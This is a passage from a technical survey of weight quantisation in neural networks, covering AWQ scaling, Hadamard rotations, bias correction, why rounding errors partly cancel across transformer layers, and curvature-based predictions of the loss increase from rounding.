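Minimising the weight error brings the rounded weights at least as close to the originals as fitting the largest weight does. Yet it destroys the accuracy of the two larger models, probably because it clips a few large weights that strongly affect the output. The same approach had helped ResNet18.

The rule in the last row finds the best scale for each channel exactly. As the scale changes, each weight keeps the same integer code over an interval, then switches to another code. While all the codes stay fixed, the output error is a quadratic function of the scale, with a minimum that is easy to calculate. The algorithm checks every interval and picks the scale with the lowest error.

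### Scaling by activation size

AWQ also takes the inputs into account, but it changes the weights before rounding them. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, first tested which weights most need protection. Rounding OPT-6.7B, an older open model from Meta, to 3 bits in groups of 128 raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. They then kept 1% of the input channels (columns of W, each holding all the weights that multiply the same input) at 16 bits. Keeping the channels with the largest weights lowered perplexity only to 22.37, and keeping random channels gave 24.23. Keeping the channels with the largest activations lowered it to 11.39.

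Matrices that mix 3-bit and 16-bit weights are awkward for hardware, so AWQ protects the important channels in another way:

1. Multiply all the weights of the channel by a factor s greater than 1.
2. Divide the channel's input by s, which leaves the exact output unchanged.
3. Round the enlarged weights as usual.

If the enlarged weights are still smaller than the largest weight in their group, the step stays the same, and so does the typical rounding error of 0.29Δ. But this error now multiplies x/s instead of x, so its effect on the output is s times smaller.

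Perplexity fell to 11.92 with s = 2 for the most active 1% of channels, but was slightly worse, at 12.36, with s = 4. At s = 4, the enlarged weights were more often the largest in their group, which made the average step 21% coarser, compared with 4% at s = 2. The coarser step increased the errors of the other channels.

Lin and colleagues therefore set s to the channel's average activation magnitude raised to a power α, and search between 0 and 1 for the α that gives the lowest output error on calibration data. At α = 0.5, a channel with activations 16 times as large as another's gets a factor 4 times as large. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) derives the best exponent from the same trade-off between the enlarged channel and the rest of its group, and explains why these searches usually find values between 0.25 and 0.5.

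The benefit can disappear on other formats. *Scale-QLoRA* (2026) found that AWQ gained almost nothing on blocks of 32 weights with power-of-two scales, as in MXFP4. In nine matrices from a DeepSeek model, a separate factor for each channel raised the weight error to 1.79 times that of plain rounding, while one common factor per block left it unchanged. Separate factors widen the range of values within a block, all of which must share one scale. AWQ is designed to allow some extra weight error in order to reduce output error, but this format left little room for that reduction.

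### Rotations

A rotation spreads an outlier over many weights. If R is an orthogonal matrix, one that preserves the length of every vector, then Wx = (WRᵀ)(Rx). One can therefore rotate each row of W, round the result, and rotate the input to match. R is usually a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are +1 or −1 times a common factor, so applying it takes little more than additions and subtractions.

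Rounding the four weights (20, 1, −1, 0) to the grid from −7 to 7 requires a step of 20/7, or 2.86, so the two small weights become zero. A Hadamard rotation turns the four weights into (10, 9, 11, 10). The largest is now 11, so the step falls to 1.57. Rounding the rotated weights and rotating back gives about (19.6, 0.8, −0.8, −0.8). The two small weights stay close to their original values, but the zero weight becomes −0.8. The length of the error vector falls from 1.41 to 0.91. *QAM-W* (2026) proves that the rotation adds no error of its own, because rotating back preserves the length of the error vector.

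The crest factor of d values can be as high as √d. According to Jokar, a random rotation reduces it to the order of √(log d). For 4,096 weights, it falls from at most 64 to about 4, close to the ±4σ grid in the example above. *ApexQuant* (2026) found that rotated weights behave alike across very different models. At 2 bits, the relative weight error was 0.3419 in both Phi-1.5, a language model, and Clay, a model for satellite images. The best four-value grid gives nearly the same error on a perfect bell curve.

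A fixed Hadamard matrix can fail when there are several outliers. Suppose 16 of 4,096 channels have the value 20 and the rest are near zero. If a row of the matrix has the same sign at all 16 outliers, they add up to 16 × 20/64 = 5. Giving each channel a random sign first reduces the typical sum to 1.25. *Understanding LLM Quantization through Activation-Guided Compensation and Orthogonal Residuals* (2026) shows that random signs remove this build-up on average for outlier channels in activations.

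Rotating the inputs can also take time. Some rotations merge into the neighbouring weight matrices and add no work when the model runs, but others must be computed for every token. A full Hadamard rotation of d values takes about d log₂ d additions and subtractions. *Pushing the Limits of Block Rotations in Post-Training Quantization* (2026) examines rotating within blocks of b values, which takes about d log₂ b. For 4,096 values in blocks of 32, this cuts the work from 12 operations per value to 5.

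Whether a rotation improves accuracy depends largely on the grid. Jokar concludes that spreading values out with a rotation helps on evenly spaced grids with a shared scale, but helps less on 4-bit floating-point grids, which already have closely spaced values near zero. On an ideal floating-point grid, a rotation can even do harm. The error on such a grid is proportional to the size of the weight, so the larger errors on large weights matter little if those weights multiply small inputs. A rotation mixes the channels and breaks up this pairing.

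With MXFP4, rotating within each block improves accuracy, but a fixed rotation across the full width ruins it. Jokar reports this difference without explaining it. NVFP4 has finer scales and less to gain from rotation. Jokar also examined large mixture-of-experts models released with 4-bit weights in 2025 and 2026, and none of them uses rotations or AWQ-style scaling on those weights.

At very low bit widths, rotations can still help after retraining. *SQuAT* (2026) applied quantisation-aware training to Llama-3.2-1B in several configurations, including one with 2.25 bits per weight. Leaving out the rotations raised perplexity by 0.42 to 1.65 and lowered MMLU scores by 1.9 to 3.8 points.

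Rotations cannot improve the alignment between weights and inputs, which determines whether width helps. Jokar cites a proof by Federici and colleagues (2026) that the signal-to-noise ratio of a rounded layer has two factors, one for how evenly the values spread and one for alignment, and that rotations change only the first.

### Errors that repeat on every input

Rounding changes each weight by a fixed amount δᵢ, which is the same for every example the network processes. If a neuron's i-th input averages μᵢ across examples, the neuron's output error averages Σ δᵢμᵢ. Treating the rounding errors as random hides this steady shift, which doesn't cancel out over more examples.

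Such shifts are common because inputs rarely average zero. After a ReLU, for instance, they can't be negative. Suppose 4,096 inputs each have mean 1 and vary independently with standard deviation 1. The shift is then typically 18.5Δ, and the part of the error that varies as the inputs change is also about 18.5Δ, so the constant shift accounts for about half of the mean squared error.

That half is easy to remove: subtract Σ δᵢμᵢ from the fixed number b that the neuron adds to its sum. This is called bias correction. The averages can come from calibration data, but *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction* shows how to do without any in networks with batch normalisation, a step that gives each channel a known mean β and standard deviation γ. If the values follow a bell curve, their mean after a ReLU is

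γ·φ(β/γ) + β·Φ(β/γ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area to the left of it.

In the 8-bit MobileNetV2, the correction alone raised accuracy from 0.12% to 52.02%. Some of this network's layers add up only nine products per output, so their errors are unlikely to cancel. Clipping also causes shifts. Limiting the weights to ±15 without rounding them lowered accuracy from 71.72% to 67.06%, and the correction restored it to 71.15%, so most of the harm from clipping came from a constant offset.

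Rounding the small image classifier's weights to 4 bits lowered its accuracy from 81.4% to 60.4%. Urban measured how much of each layer's rounding error was the same for every input. This steady shift made up about 40% of a layer's squared error on average. Removing it raised accuracy to 75.3%, although the errors that varied between inputs were as large as before.

Each of the classifier's filters covers a three-by-three patch of values. In smooth parts of an image these nine values are nearly equal, so the sum of the rounding errors matters more than their individual sizes. Nine errors of +0.1 steps add up to +0.9 steps. Errors of +0.4, −0.4, +0.3 and −0.3, with none on the other five weights, add up to zero, even though their total squared error is more than five times as large.

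Language models have similar shifts, even where no ReLU comes before the weights. *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (2026) found that, in a deep layer of Qwen3-0.6B, the activations of nearly all tokens point partly in the same direction. In Llama-3-8B, *D²Quant* (2026) found that rounding the attention weights produced a clear shift at the next normalisation layer, while rounding the feed-forward weights had a weaker, less regular effect. D²Quant measures the shift on a small calibration set and stores a correction in the normalisation layer. The correction removes most of the error in dimensions where the shift is large compared with its variation between tokens, but little elsewhere.

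## Why do the errors not pile up from layer to layer?

Rounding the weights of one layer to 4 bits typically puts its output off by about a tenth. Qwen3-32B has 64 blocks, each with several rounded matrices, so every block after the first receives slightly wrong inputs and adds its own error. If all these errors pointed in the same direction, the total would grow in proportion to the depth. If their directions were unrelated, it would grow with the square root of the depth, because the squares of the errors would add. In trained language models, it grows even more slowly because later errors partly cancel earlier ones.

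### The residual stream

For each token of the text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the hidden state, with 5,120 entries in Qwen3-32B. Block number ℓ takes the state, computes an update u from it, and adds the update to the state:

h_ℓ = h_ℓ₋₁ + u_ℓ.

The block's update comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. Researchers call the running sum of updates the residual stream. After the last block, the model rescales the state to a standard size, and the output layer turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

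Now run the original and the rounded model on the same text. Both start from the same state, because Chen and colleagues did not round the token embeddings. Write Δh_ℓ for the difference between the two states after block ℓ, which is the hidden error, and Δu_ℓ for the difference between the two updates. Subtracting one model's equation from the other's gives

Δh_ℓ = Δh_ℓ₋₁ + Δu_ℓ.

The hidden error that enters a block therefore comes out again in full, unless the block's own update contains something that cancels it.

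### Trained and untrained networks

The usual explanation for the small final error is that the rounded weights stay close to the originals. Chen and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of about 0.9955 between a weight matrix and its NVFP4 version, treating each matrix as one long vector. For two vectors of equal length, the distance between them divided by that length is √(2(1 − cosine)). Here that is about 0.095, the relative weight error of 9.5% given earlier.

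To test this explanation, they also rounded networks with random weights, as they are before training. Rounding caused almost the same relative weight error in the trained Qwen3-32B (9.48%) as in the random one (9.51%). But the final hidden error was 5.5 times larger in the random network, and 6.7 times larger relative to the hidden state. The untrained versions of other models also had larger relative hidden errors than the trained ones, by a factor of 4.0 for Gemma3-4B, 5.9 for OLMo3-32B and 7.9 for Qwen3-8B. In OLMo3-7B the absolute error was 20.2 times larger in the untrained model, but the relative error, which is fairer for comparing networks, was only 3.7 times larger because the untrained model's hidden state is also longer.

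In the untrained Qwen3-32B, the hidden error grew roughly as ℓ^0.80 over the 64 blocks. Unrelated errors of constant size would give ℓ^0.5, but here the new errors also became larger with depth. The relative error grew as ℓ^0.30. In the trained network, the relative error grew about three times more slowly than in the untrained one over the second half of the blocks.

An untrained network differs from a trained one in many ways, so this comparison can't show which property protects the trained network. It does show that small weight errors alone are not enough to keep errors from piling up across layers.

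### How a new error can cancel an old one

The squared length of a sum of two vectors is the sum of their squared lengths plus twice their inner product. Applied to the hidden error, this gives

‖Δh_ℓ‖² − ‖Δh_ℓ₋₁‖² = ‖Δu_ℓ‖² + 2⟨Δh_ℓ₋₁, Δu_ℓ⟩.

The first term on the right is never negative, so it cannot reduce the error. The second depends on the angle between the new error and the inherited one. It is zero at 90 degrees and negative at larger angles, a case Chen and colleagues call counteraction.

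Suppose the inherited error, Δh, has length 10 and the new error, Δu, has length 3. If they point the same way, the total error has length 13. If they are perpendicular, it has length √109, or about 10.4. If the cosine of the angle between them is −0.15, the squared length is 10² + 3² + 2 × 10 × 3 × (−0.15) = 100, so the length stays at 10. In general, the error stops growing when the cosine falls to −‖Δu‖/(2‖Δh‖). When the new error is much smaller than the inherited one, even a slight tendency to oppose it is enough to stop the growth.

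Over the first 48 blocks of the trained Qwen3-32B, counteraction cancelled 50.2% of the summed squared new errors. In the untrained network, the direction term did not exceed 0.16% of the squared new error in any block.

The relative error also depends on how the hidden state itself grows. Let R_ℓ = ‖Δh_ℓ‖/‖h_ℓ‖ be the relative hidden error and r_ℓ = ‖Δu_ℓ‖/‖u_ℓ‖ the relative error of the update. Chen and colleagues show that R_ℓ² − R_ℓ₋₁² is exactly the sum of three terms:

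1. (‖u_ℓ‖²/‖h_ℓ‖²)(r_ℓ² − R_ℓ₋₁²), which is positive when the update is relatively less accurate than the state it joins.
2. 2⟨Δh_ℓ₋₁, Δu_ℓ⟩/‖h_ℓ‖², which is negative under counteraction.
3. −2⟨h_ℓ₋₁, u_ℓ⟩R_ℓ₋₁²/‖h_ℓ‖², which is negative when the update points along the state and so lengthens it, making the same error relatively smaller.

Summed over all 64 blocks of the trained model, counteraction cancelled 63.4% of the first term and the lengthening of the state cancelled another 18.4%. In the untrained model, the second and third terms together came to 0.09% of the first. (These averages leave out the rare positions where the error explodes.)

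The cancellation explains only part of the gap between the networks. If the first term stayed the same size, losing both negative terms would multiply the final relative error by 1/√0.182, or about 2.3, but the measured gap was 6.7. The first term must therefore also be roughly eight times as large in the untrained network.

The first term also explains why the error is larger on some texts than on others. From about block 36 on, Qwen3-32B accumulates relative error faster on the school mathematics of GSM8K than on the web pages of C4. The updates are about equally long on both, but the hidden state is shorter on GSM8K, so each update and its error are larger relative to the state. Chen and colleagues rescaled the late updates on GSM8K until the ratio of update to state matched that on C4. The final error fell from about 35% of the state's length to about 25% (from 0.121 to 0.062 in squared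 relative error).

### Removing the cancellation

A negative term in an equation doesn't prove that the network depends on it, so Chen and colleagues changed the direction of the new errors in blocks 17 to 48 of Qwen3-32B, where counteraction is strongest, while keeping their lengths. In the removal test, they made each new error perpendicular to the inherited one. In the reversal test, they flipped the sign of each new error that opposed the inherited one, so that the new error added to the inherited error instead. The rest of the network then ran on the altered states.

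Removal made the final relative hidden error 2.94 times larger, and reversal made it 8.41 times larger. The predicted probabilities also moved much further from those of the original model. Reversal replaces a helpful error with a harmful one, so it overstates what the network would lose without counteraction. Removal is the fairer test, and a roughly threefold increase from changing half of the blocks is still large.

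Removing the counteraction also increased the first term of the relative-error equation 4.3-fold, even though the test did not change the length of each new error at the moment of intervention. A larger hidden error disturbs the inputs of later blocks, which adds to the errors in their updates. Counteraction therefore limits the error in two ways, by cancelling part of it directly and by keeping the inputs of later blocks closer to normal. The second effect probably accounts for much of the eightfold difference between trained and untrained networks.

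The smaller Qwen3-8B gave a similar result. Removing counteraction in blocks 6 to 23 multiplied the final squared relative error by 4.8, or the error itself by about 2.2.

### Where the opposition comes from

A block's update differs from the original for two reasons: its weights are rounded, and its input is already wrong. Let F be the original block and F̂ the rounded one, and let h and ĥ be their inputs. Then the new error splits exactly into two parts:

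Δu = [F̂(h) − F(h)] + [F̂(ĥ) − F̂(h)].

The first bracket is the direct effect of rounding the weights, with the input held fixed. The second is the block's response to the error in its input, with the weights held fixed. Chen and colleagues ran every block of Qwen3-32B with each combination of weights and input and found that the response contributed 99.9% of the counteraction. The direct effect was 84% as large as the response, but its cosine with the inherited error stayed within 0.02 of zero in every block. They got nearly the same result when they split the error the other way, with the original block's response in the second bracket.

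Rounding causes the errors but has almost nothing to do with cancelling them, because a trained block tends to counteract a disturbance in its input whether or not its own weights are rounded.

For a small disturbance Δh, the response is approximately JΔh, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the update with respect to the block's input. The direction term in the recurrence is then about 2⟨Δh, JΔh⟩, which depends only on the symmetric part of J, the average of J and its transpose. If Δh lies along an eigenvector of the symmetric part with eigenvalue −1, the inner product is minus the squared length of Δh, which corresponds to a full reversal. If the eigenvalue is zero, the block does not oppose the disturbance, and if it is positive, the block reinforces it.

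*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured these eigenvalues in the unrounded Llama 3.1 8B and found that about 3,000 of the 4,096 were negative. An error spread over many directions should therefore be opposed in most of them, whatever its source. The count alone doesn't guarantee a net reduction, since a few large positive eigenvalues could outweigh many small negative ones, but it fits the negative cosines that Chen and colleagues measured.

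In a study of how layers normally work together, Patrawala and colleagues compared the updates of different layers over about 100,000 tokens. The updates of neighbouring layers partly cancelled, with an average cosine of about −0.2. For unrelated vectors with 4,096 entries, even a cosine of −0.1 would be about six standard deviations below the mean of zero. The updates of layers further apart did not cancel in this way.

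To check that one layer causes the next layer's reaction, researchers scaled a layer's update up or down before passing it on. The next layer's opposition to the update rose or fell almost in proportion. When they deleted the update, the next layer often added some of it back, especially early in the network. This resembles the self-repair studied in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), in which later parts of a language model compensate for a disabled earlier part.

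Counteraction is related to opposition between neighbouring updates but distinct from it. In Qwen3-32B, the update and the accumulated hidden state point broadly the same way in 65.6% of the blocks, while the new error and the accumulated error oppose each other in 82.5%. Blocks mostly add to the state that the text produces and reduce departures from it, rather than simply shrinking whatever they receive.

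Patrawala and colleagues found the opposition in five of the seven model families they examined, but not in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. If the two effects have the same source, counteraction should be weak in GPT-2 and Phi, and their hidden errors should grow faster for the same weight error. Chen and colleagues tested neither family.

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, followed the errors through Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion weights, rounded to 3 bits with GPTQ. They describe the squared relative error by

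R_ℓ₊₁ ≈ G_ℓR_ℓ + Q_ℓ,

where R_ℓ now stands for the squared relative error entering block ℓ, Q_ℓ for the error the block newly introduces, and G_ℓ for the factor by which it multiplies the inherited error. Iterating this equation with the measured G and Q closely reproduced the error at each depth. Inherited error made up most of the total throughout, so what happened to old errors mattered more than the size of new ones. In the middle of the network, G stayed above 1 in the smaller models but was near or slightly below 1 in the larger ones.

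A third term, for the interaction between inherited and new error, was comparatively small. This is compatible with counteraction because Zhou and colleagues count a block's response to its input as part of G. Its small size is also consistent with the finding that the direct effect of rounding has no consistent direction. The amplification in small models is harder to reconcile with counteraction. It could mean that counteraction is weaker in small networks, or that it cannot offset enough of the larger errors at 3 bits.

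The source of the cancellation also matters for rounding methods that try to compensate for inherited error. If inherited and direct errors tended to cancel, removing the inherited error would leave the direct error uncancelled. *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?* (2026) looked for such cases in two small language models. With the direct rounding errors held fixed, it found no layer where the errors cancelled enough for the correction to do harm.

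### Noise that fades in image classifiers

Researchers had seen trained networks suppress disturbances before. In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) added random noise to the input of one layer of VGG-19, an image classifier. The noise was 10% as long as the original input, and its relative size fell rapidly as it passed through later layers.

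One explanation is that a trained matrix amplifies some directions much more than others, and the signal lies mainly along the amplified ones, while random noise spreads evenly over all directions. Suppose a matrix multiplies one of 100 directions by 10 and leaves the other 99 unchanged. A signal of length 1 along the amplified direction comes out with length 10. Noise of length 0.1 has a hundredth of its squared length in each direction, so it comes out with length √(0.0001 × (100 + 99)), or about 0.14. The noise falls from 10% of the signal's length to 1.4%.

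For noise spread evenly over n directions, each matrix multiplies the squared relative error on average by

‖M‖²‖x‖² / (n‖Mx‖²),

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. Arora and colleagues define a layer's cushion as the smallest value of ‖Mx‖/(‖M‖‖x‖) over the training data, so a larger cushion means less sensitivity to noise. In VGG-19, the cushion was much larger after training than in a random network, especially in the later layers. It was also larger in a network trained on correctly labelled images than in one trained on shuffled labels. They wanted to explain why networks make good predictions on new data, and the fact that a network can be compressed was a step in that proof.

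The argument doesn't carry over directly to transformers. In VGG-19, an error can reach the next layer only through the weight matrix, so it shrinks relative to the signal if the matrix amplifies the signal more. In a transformer, the error also travels unchanged along the residual stream, so a block can reduce it only by adding an update that opposes it. *Effective Interplay between Sparsity and Quantization* (2024) reports that when one layer of the language model OPT-2.7B was rounded and all others were left exact, the relative error stayed at about the same level through the rest of the network instead of fading.

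### From the final state to the next token

Counteraction slows the growth of the hidden error, but a large error remains at the end. In Qwen3-32B, the final error averaged about 24.5% of the length of the state over three text collections, which seems too much for a model whose loss rose by only a few hundredths.

Most of this error is a change of direction. If ρ is the ratio of the two states' lengths and α the angle between them, the squared relative error is exactly

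(ρ − 1)² + 2ρ(1 − cos α).

The second part, from the angle, made up 88.9% to 98.7% of the total across depths. At the input to the output layer, the state's length had changed by 3.7% on average and its direction by 12.5°. A change in length alone would multiply all token scores by the same factor and leave their order unchanged.

The output layer has one vector w for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the inner product ⟨w, h⟩ = ‖w‖‖h‖cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and the state h. When h turned by 12.5°, θ changed by only 0.16° on average, about 79 times less.

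The reason is that a turn changes the angle to w only as far as it moves the state towards w or away from it. In three dimensions, a random turn often does so to a considerable extent. In 5,120 dimensions, the state can turn in 5,119 perpendicular directions, and a random turn has only a tiny component along any one of them. For small α, Chen and colleagues derive an average change in θ of about

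α√(2/(π(d − 1))),

where d is the number of dimensions. This predicts a reduction of 89.7 times for Qwen3-32B. The derivation assumes that the state is equally likely to turn in any perpendicular direction. Real rounding errors need not behave this way, and the measured angles changed somewhat more than predicted, but the assumption gives roughly the right size.

High dimensions also shrink the differences between tokens, so the reduction is less reassuring than it sounds. Two unrelated vectors with 5,120 entries typically lie within about 0.8° of a right angle. A change of 0.16° is not negligible on that scale, and its importance depends on how far a token's vector is from perpendicular to the state.

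For a token with a nonzero score z, the relative change in score is

Δz/z = (ρ cos α − 1) + ρ tan θ sin α · q,

where q is the component of the turn towards the token's vector. The first part is the same for every token and doesn't alter their order. The second part grows with tan θ, so it is smaller for tokens whose vectors lie closer to the state. With a turn of 12.5°, its typical size is about 4.9% for a cosine of 0.05, but only 1.2% for a cosine of 0.2. Highly ranked tokens tend to have the larger cosines, and Chen and colleagues found that their scores did change least in relative terms. In untrained networks, the relative changes were much larger.

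However, small relative changes in the scores don't guarantee stable probabilities, because probabilities depend on the differences between scores, and a small percentage change in a large score can change those differences a lot. In absolute terms, the second part is ‖w‖‖h‖ρ sin θ sin α · q. Since sin θ is close to 1 even for a cosine of 0.3, this is about as large for a top token as for any other token with a vector of the same length.

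What protects the top probabilities is the way the model converts scores into probabilities. For each token,

Δ log p = Δz − (average of Δz over all tokens, weighted by probability) − KL,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the whole distribution has moved. A very probable token dominates the weighted average, so most of its own change cancels. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and rounding raises the first one's score by 0.3. Its log-probability rises by only 0.013, while that of the other falls by 0.29. Chen and colleagues found this pattern across the vocabulary, with the smallest changes in log-probability at the top ranks. When several tokens are about equally probable, none of them has this protection, which fits the earlier finding that most changes of the top token occur where the choice was close.

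The geometry was similar in six models from the Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families. Their final states turned by 5.8° to 21.7°, depending on the model and the text, but the average angle to the token vectors never changed by more than 0.4°.

### When counteraction appears and how widely it holds

Counteraction develops during pretraining. In OLMo3-7B, the cosine between new and inherited errors was close to zero before training and became clearly negative in later checkpoints. Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion weights changed in the same way. The opposition between neighbouring layers that Patrawala and colleagues found also develops during training. In the original OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training, visible in the middle layers after 21%, and stronger and more widespread by the end.

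The cancellation also appears in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Rounding the activations, or both the activations and the weights, gives nearly the same pattern of cosines from block to block, as we would expect if the cancellation is a reaction to any disturbance.

The rounding method makes little difference to the pattern. In Qwen3-4B with NVFP4 weights, the block-by-block cosines under GPTQ and AWQ correlated above 0.998 with those under round-to-nearest. Counteraction also appeared with an evenly spaced 4-bit grid and one scale for every 128 weights. But the final hidden errors and output changes differed between methods, and stronger counteraction did not always go with better predictions. Counteraction therefore helps explain why networks tolerate rounding, but it is a poor guide to choosing a method.

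Looped transformers, which run the same blocks over the hidden state several times before predicting a token, are a partial exception. *LoopQuant* (2026) measured the relative error in the hidden states of two such models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, after rounding both weights and activations to 4 bits. With conventional rounding methods, the error built up over the passes and spiked around the start of each new pass. Blocks that limit errors during one pass may do so less well when their input is their own output from the previous pass, which already contains errors.

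The evidence for ordinary transformers also has gaps. Chen and colleagues compared the models one token at a time and did not study how the errors develop when each model generates its own text. The shares of error that cancel are averages, and the error for a particular token can change very differently from layer to layer.

Nobody has yet shown why training produces counteraction. Chen and colleagues suggest that it may come from the randomness of training, in which each step uses only a small sample of the data. Such noise may favour networks that react little to small disturbances. To explain the opposition between layers, Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer may write several possible interpretations of a token into the state, and the next may remove those that don't fit the context. For the last digits of a long number, for example, these could be "hundred", "thousand" and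 "million". They did not test this idea directly. If it is right, the process that removes wrong interpretations may also remove part of the rounding error. Training otherwise identical networks with different amounts of random noise would help to separate the two explanations.

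## How does the curvature of the loss set the cost of rounding?

Rounding damage can also be estimated without following errors from layer to layer. Treat the loss as a function of all the weights at once, and ask how steeply it rises around the trained network. Let w be the list of all weights and δ the list of their rounding errors. For a smooth loss, Taylor's formula gives

L(w + δ) − L(w) = gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ + r.

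The gradient g contains the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how those slopes change. *BARQ* (2026) bounds the remainder r by a constant times the cube of the length of δ. Halving every rounding error therefore halves the gradient term, quarters the curvature term and divides the bound on the remainder by eight.

### Why the gradient term is small

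The first term is zero at an exact minimum of the loss, because the gradient is zero there. Training only gets close to a minimum, and *VisionMX* (2026) warns that pretraining alone doesn't guarantee a zero gradient. But the term also shrinks if each rounding error is as likely to be positive as negative. The products gᵢδᵢ then average zero, and most of them cancel in the sum, which typically has size Δ‖g‖/√12 for a single rounding of the network.

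Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Sensitive Weights via Post-quantization Integral*, calculated this term for Llama 3.2 1B at 4 bits, rounding each of its 16 layers separately. It was positive in eight layers and negative in the other eight. The largest value was 0.0013, a fifth of the loss increase from rounding that layer. When they rounded all layers together, the terms mostly cancelled and left 0.0009, while the loss rose by 0.100.

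Methods that adjust the remaining weights after each rounding step cannot always ignore the gradient. *First-Order Error Matters* (2025) argues that these adjustments move the weights away from the trained point, to places where the gradient is no longer negligible.

### The trace formula

Written out, the curvature term is ½ Σ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ, summed over all pairs of weights. Suppose the errors have mean zero and variance Δ²/12 and are uncorrelated. Then δᵢδⱼ averages zero for two different weights and Δ²/12 for a weight paired with itself. Only the diagonal of H remains:

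expected damage = ½ · (Δ²/12) · Σ Hᵢᵢ = (Δ²/24) tr(H),

where tr(H), the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. *Q-PACE* (2026) makes the same assumptions but gives each layer its own error variance, so each layer contributes its own trace.

With a grid step of Δ = 0.01 and tr(H) = 10⁴, the expected increase in loss is 0.0001 × 10,000/24, or about 0.042 nats (the unit of a loss that uses natural logarithms), which raises perplexity by about 4%. Halving the step cuts the expected increase in loss to a quarter, about 0.010 nats.

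The trace also equals the sum of the curvatures along any full set of perpendicular directions. A random error spreads evenly over these directions, so the average curvature determines how much the loss rises, and a few steep directions hardly matter. If the network in the example has a million weights, its average curvature is 0.01 and the squared length of the error is 10⁶ × Δ²/12, or 8.3. Half their product is 0.042, as before. If the steepest direction had a curvature of 100 and the whole error lay along it, the formula would give 417, ten thousand times as much. A network can therefore be very sensitive to certain changes in its weights and still survive rounding, because rounding is unlikely to produce those changes.

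### Predicting damage from Fisher information

The full Hessian of a language model is far too large to compute. *Optimal Formats for Weight Quantisation* (Orr, Ribar and Luschi, 2025) replaces the loss with the KL divergence between the original and the rounded model's predictions. This divergence is zero when the weights are unchanged and is never negative, so its gradient is zero at the original weights, even if training was incomplete. Its curvature there is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's predicted probabilities change with each weight. Estimating the diagonal of this matrix takes about as much compute as a few steps of training.

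Orr and colleagues approximate the divergence by multiplying each weight matrix's squared rounding error by its average Fisher information, summing over all matrices, and halving the result. Since one more bit quarters the squared error, this approximation implies that a matrix with four times the Fisher information of another should get one more bit if their weights are equally large.

In tests on 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Phi families, the rule clearly beat a uniform bit width in eight and saved up to 0.25 bits per weight. The exceptions were mainly Gemma models, in which the Fisher information also did not predict the divergence.

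### Flat minima need fewer digits

The link between curvature and precision is older than the rounding of large models. In *Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) looked for large connected regions of weight settings that all give nearly the same small error. Many weights need only a few digits in these flat regions, rather than the many they need in a sharp minimum.

To count the digits, they put a box around the trained weights, with one side for each weight, and make it as large as they can while the network's outputs stay nearly the same everywhere inside. Half the length of a side is that weight's tolerance. Storing a weight means repeatedly halving the interval of values it could take, using one bit each time to record which half contains the weight, until the remaining interval lies within the tolerance. For a weight between −1 and 1, this takes four or five bits if the tolerance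 is 0.1, and ten or eleven if it is 0.001.

The curvature of the loss determines how much rounding error a weight can tolerate. If the loss has curvature h in one weight, an error of d raises the loss by ½hd², so a permitted rise of ε allows an error of up to √(2ε/h). Dividing the curvature by four doubles this tolerance and saves one bit, as in the rule for Fisher information.

The box condition is stricter than rounding requires. Every point in the box must be acceptable, including corners where every weight is off by its full tolerance in the most harmful direction. The trace formula describes the average error, which is much smaller than this worst case. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also had a different aim. They expected networks that need few bits to make better predictions on new data, and designed a training method that searches for large boxes.

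### The linearity theorem

Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, used the second-order expansion to predict perplexity. Let t_l be the relative weight error of matrix l. For small enough errors, the theorem says,

expected perplexity after rounding ≈ original perplexity + Σ α_l t_l²,

with the sum running over all rounded matrices. The coefficient α_l depends on the trained network but not on the rounding method. The theorem is linear in the squared errors, so doubling a matrix's relative error quadruples its contribution.

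It rests on three assumptions:

1. The trained weights are a local minimum of perplexity, which removes the gradient term. Rounding that is unbiased, meaning that each weight's error averages zero, makes this assumption unnecessary.
2. Perplexity is three times continuously differentiable near the trained weights.
3. The Hessian has roughly the same curvature c_l for every weight in matrix l, and almost no interaction between different weights.

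Under the third assumption, an error δ_l in matrix l adds ½c_l‖δ_l‖² to the perplexity. Since ‖δ_l‖ = t_l‖W_l‖, this equals ½c_l‖W_l‖²t_l², which gives α_l = ½c_l‖W_l‖².

This assumption is the most doubtful. Malinovskii and colleagues checked it on OPT-125M, a small language model. The Hessian of even one 768 × 768 matrix in that model has about 350 billion entries, so they computed it only for small subsets of the weights, where the diagonal entries dominated. This is weak support, because a very large number of small off-diagonal entries could still have a large combined effect.

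Other work contradicts the assumption for ordinary weights. AWQ works only because some input channels matter far more than others. In the Llama-3 models that Amboage and colleagues tested, scales chosen to minimise t_l did far more damage than scales fitted to the largest weight, presumably because the errors fell on weights with high curvature.

Under the trace formula, if rounding errors are random, uncorrelated and equally large on average throughout a matrix, the expected increase in loss depends only on the size of the errors and the matrix's average curvature, even when its weights differ in importance. Randomly rotating the matrix before rounding brings the errors closer to this condition. HIGGS, the rounding method that Malinovskii and colleagues built on the theorem, applies a random Hadamard rotation and then rounds to a grid that minimizes squared error for weights with a bell-shaped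 distribution.

They tested the prediction on Llama 3.1 8B, rounded with HIGGS at 2 to 8 bits. To find the coefficients, they added random noise to one matrix at a time, measured the perplexity at 15 noise levels, and fitted a straight line against t². The predictions were close to the measured perplexity above about 3 bits but diverged from it at lower bit widths.

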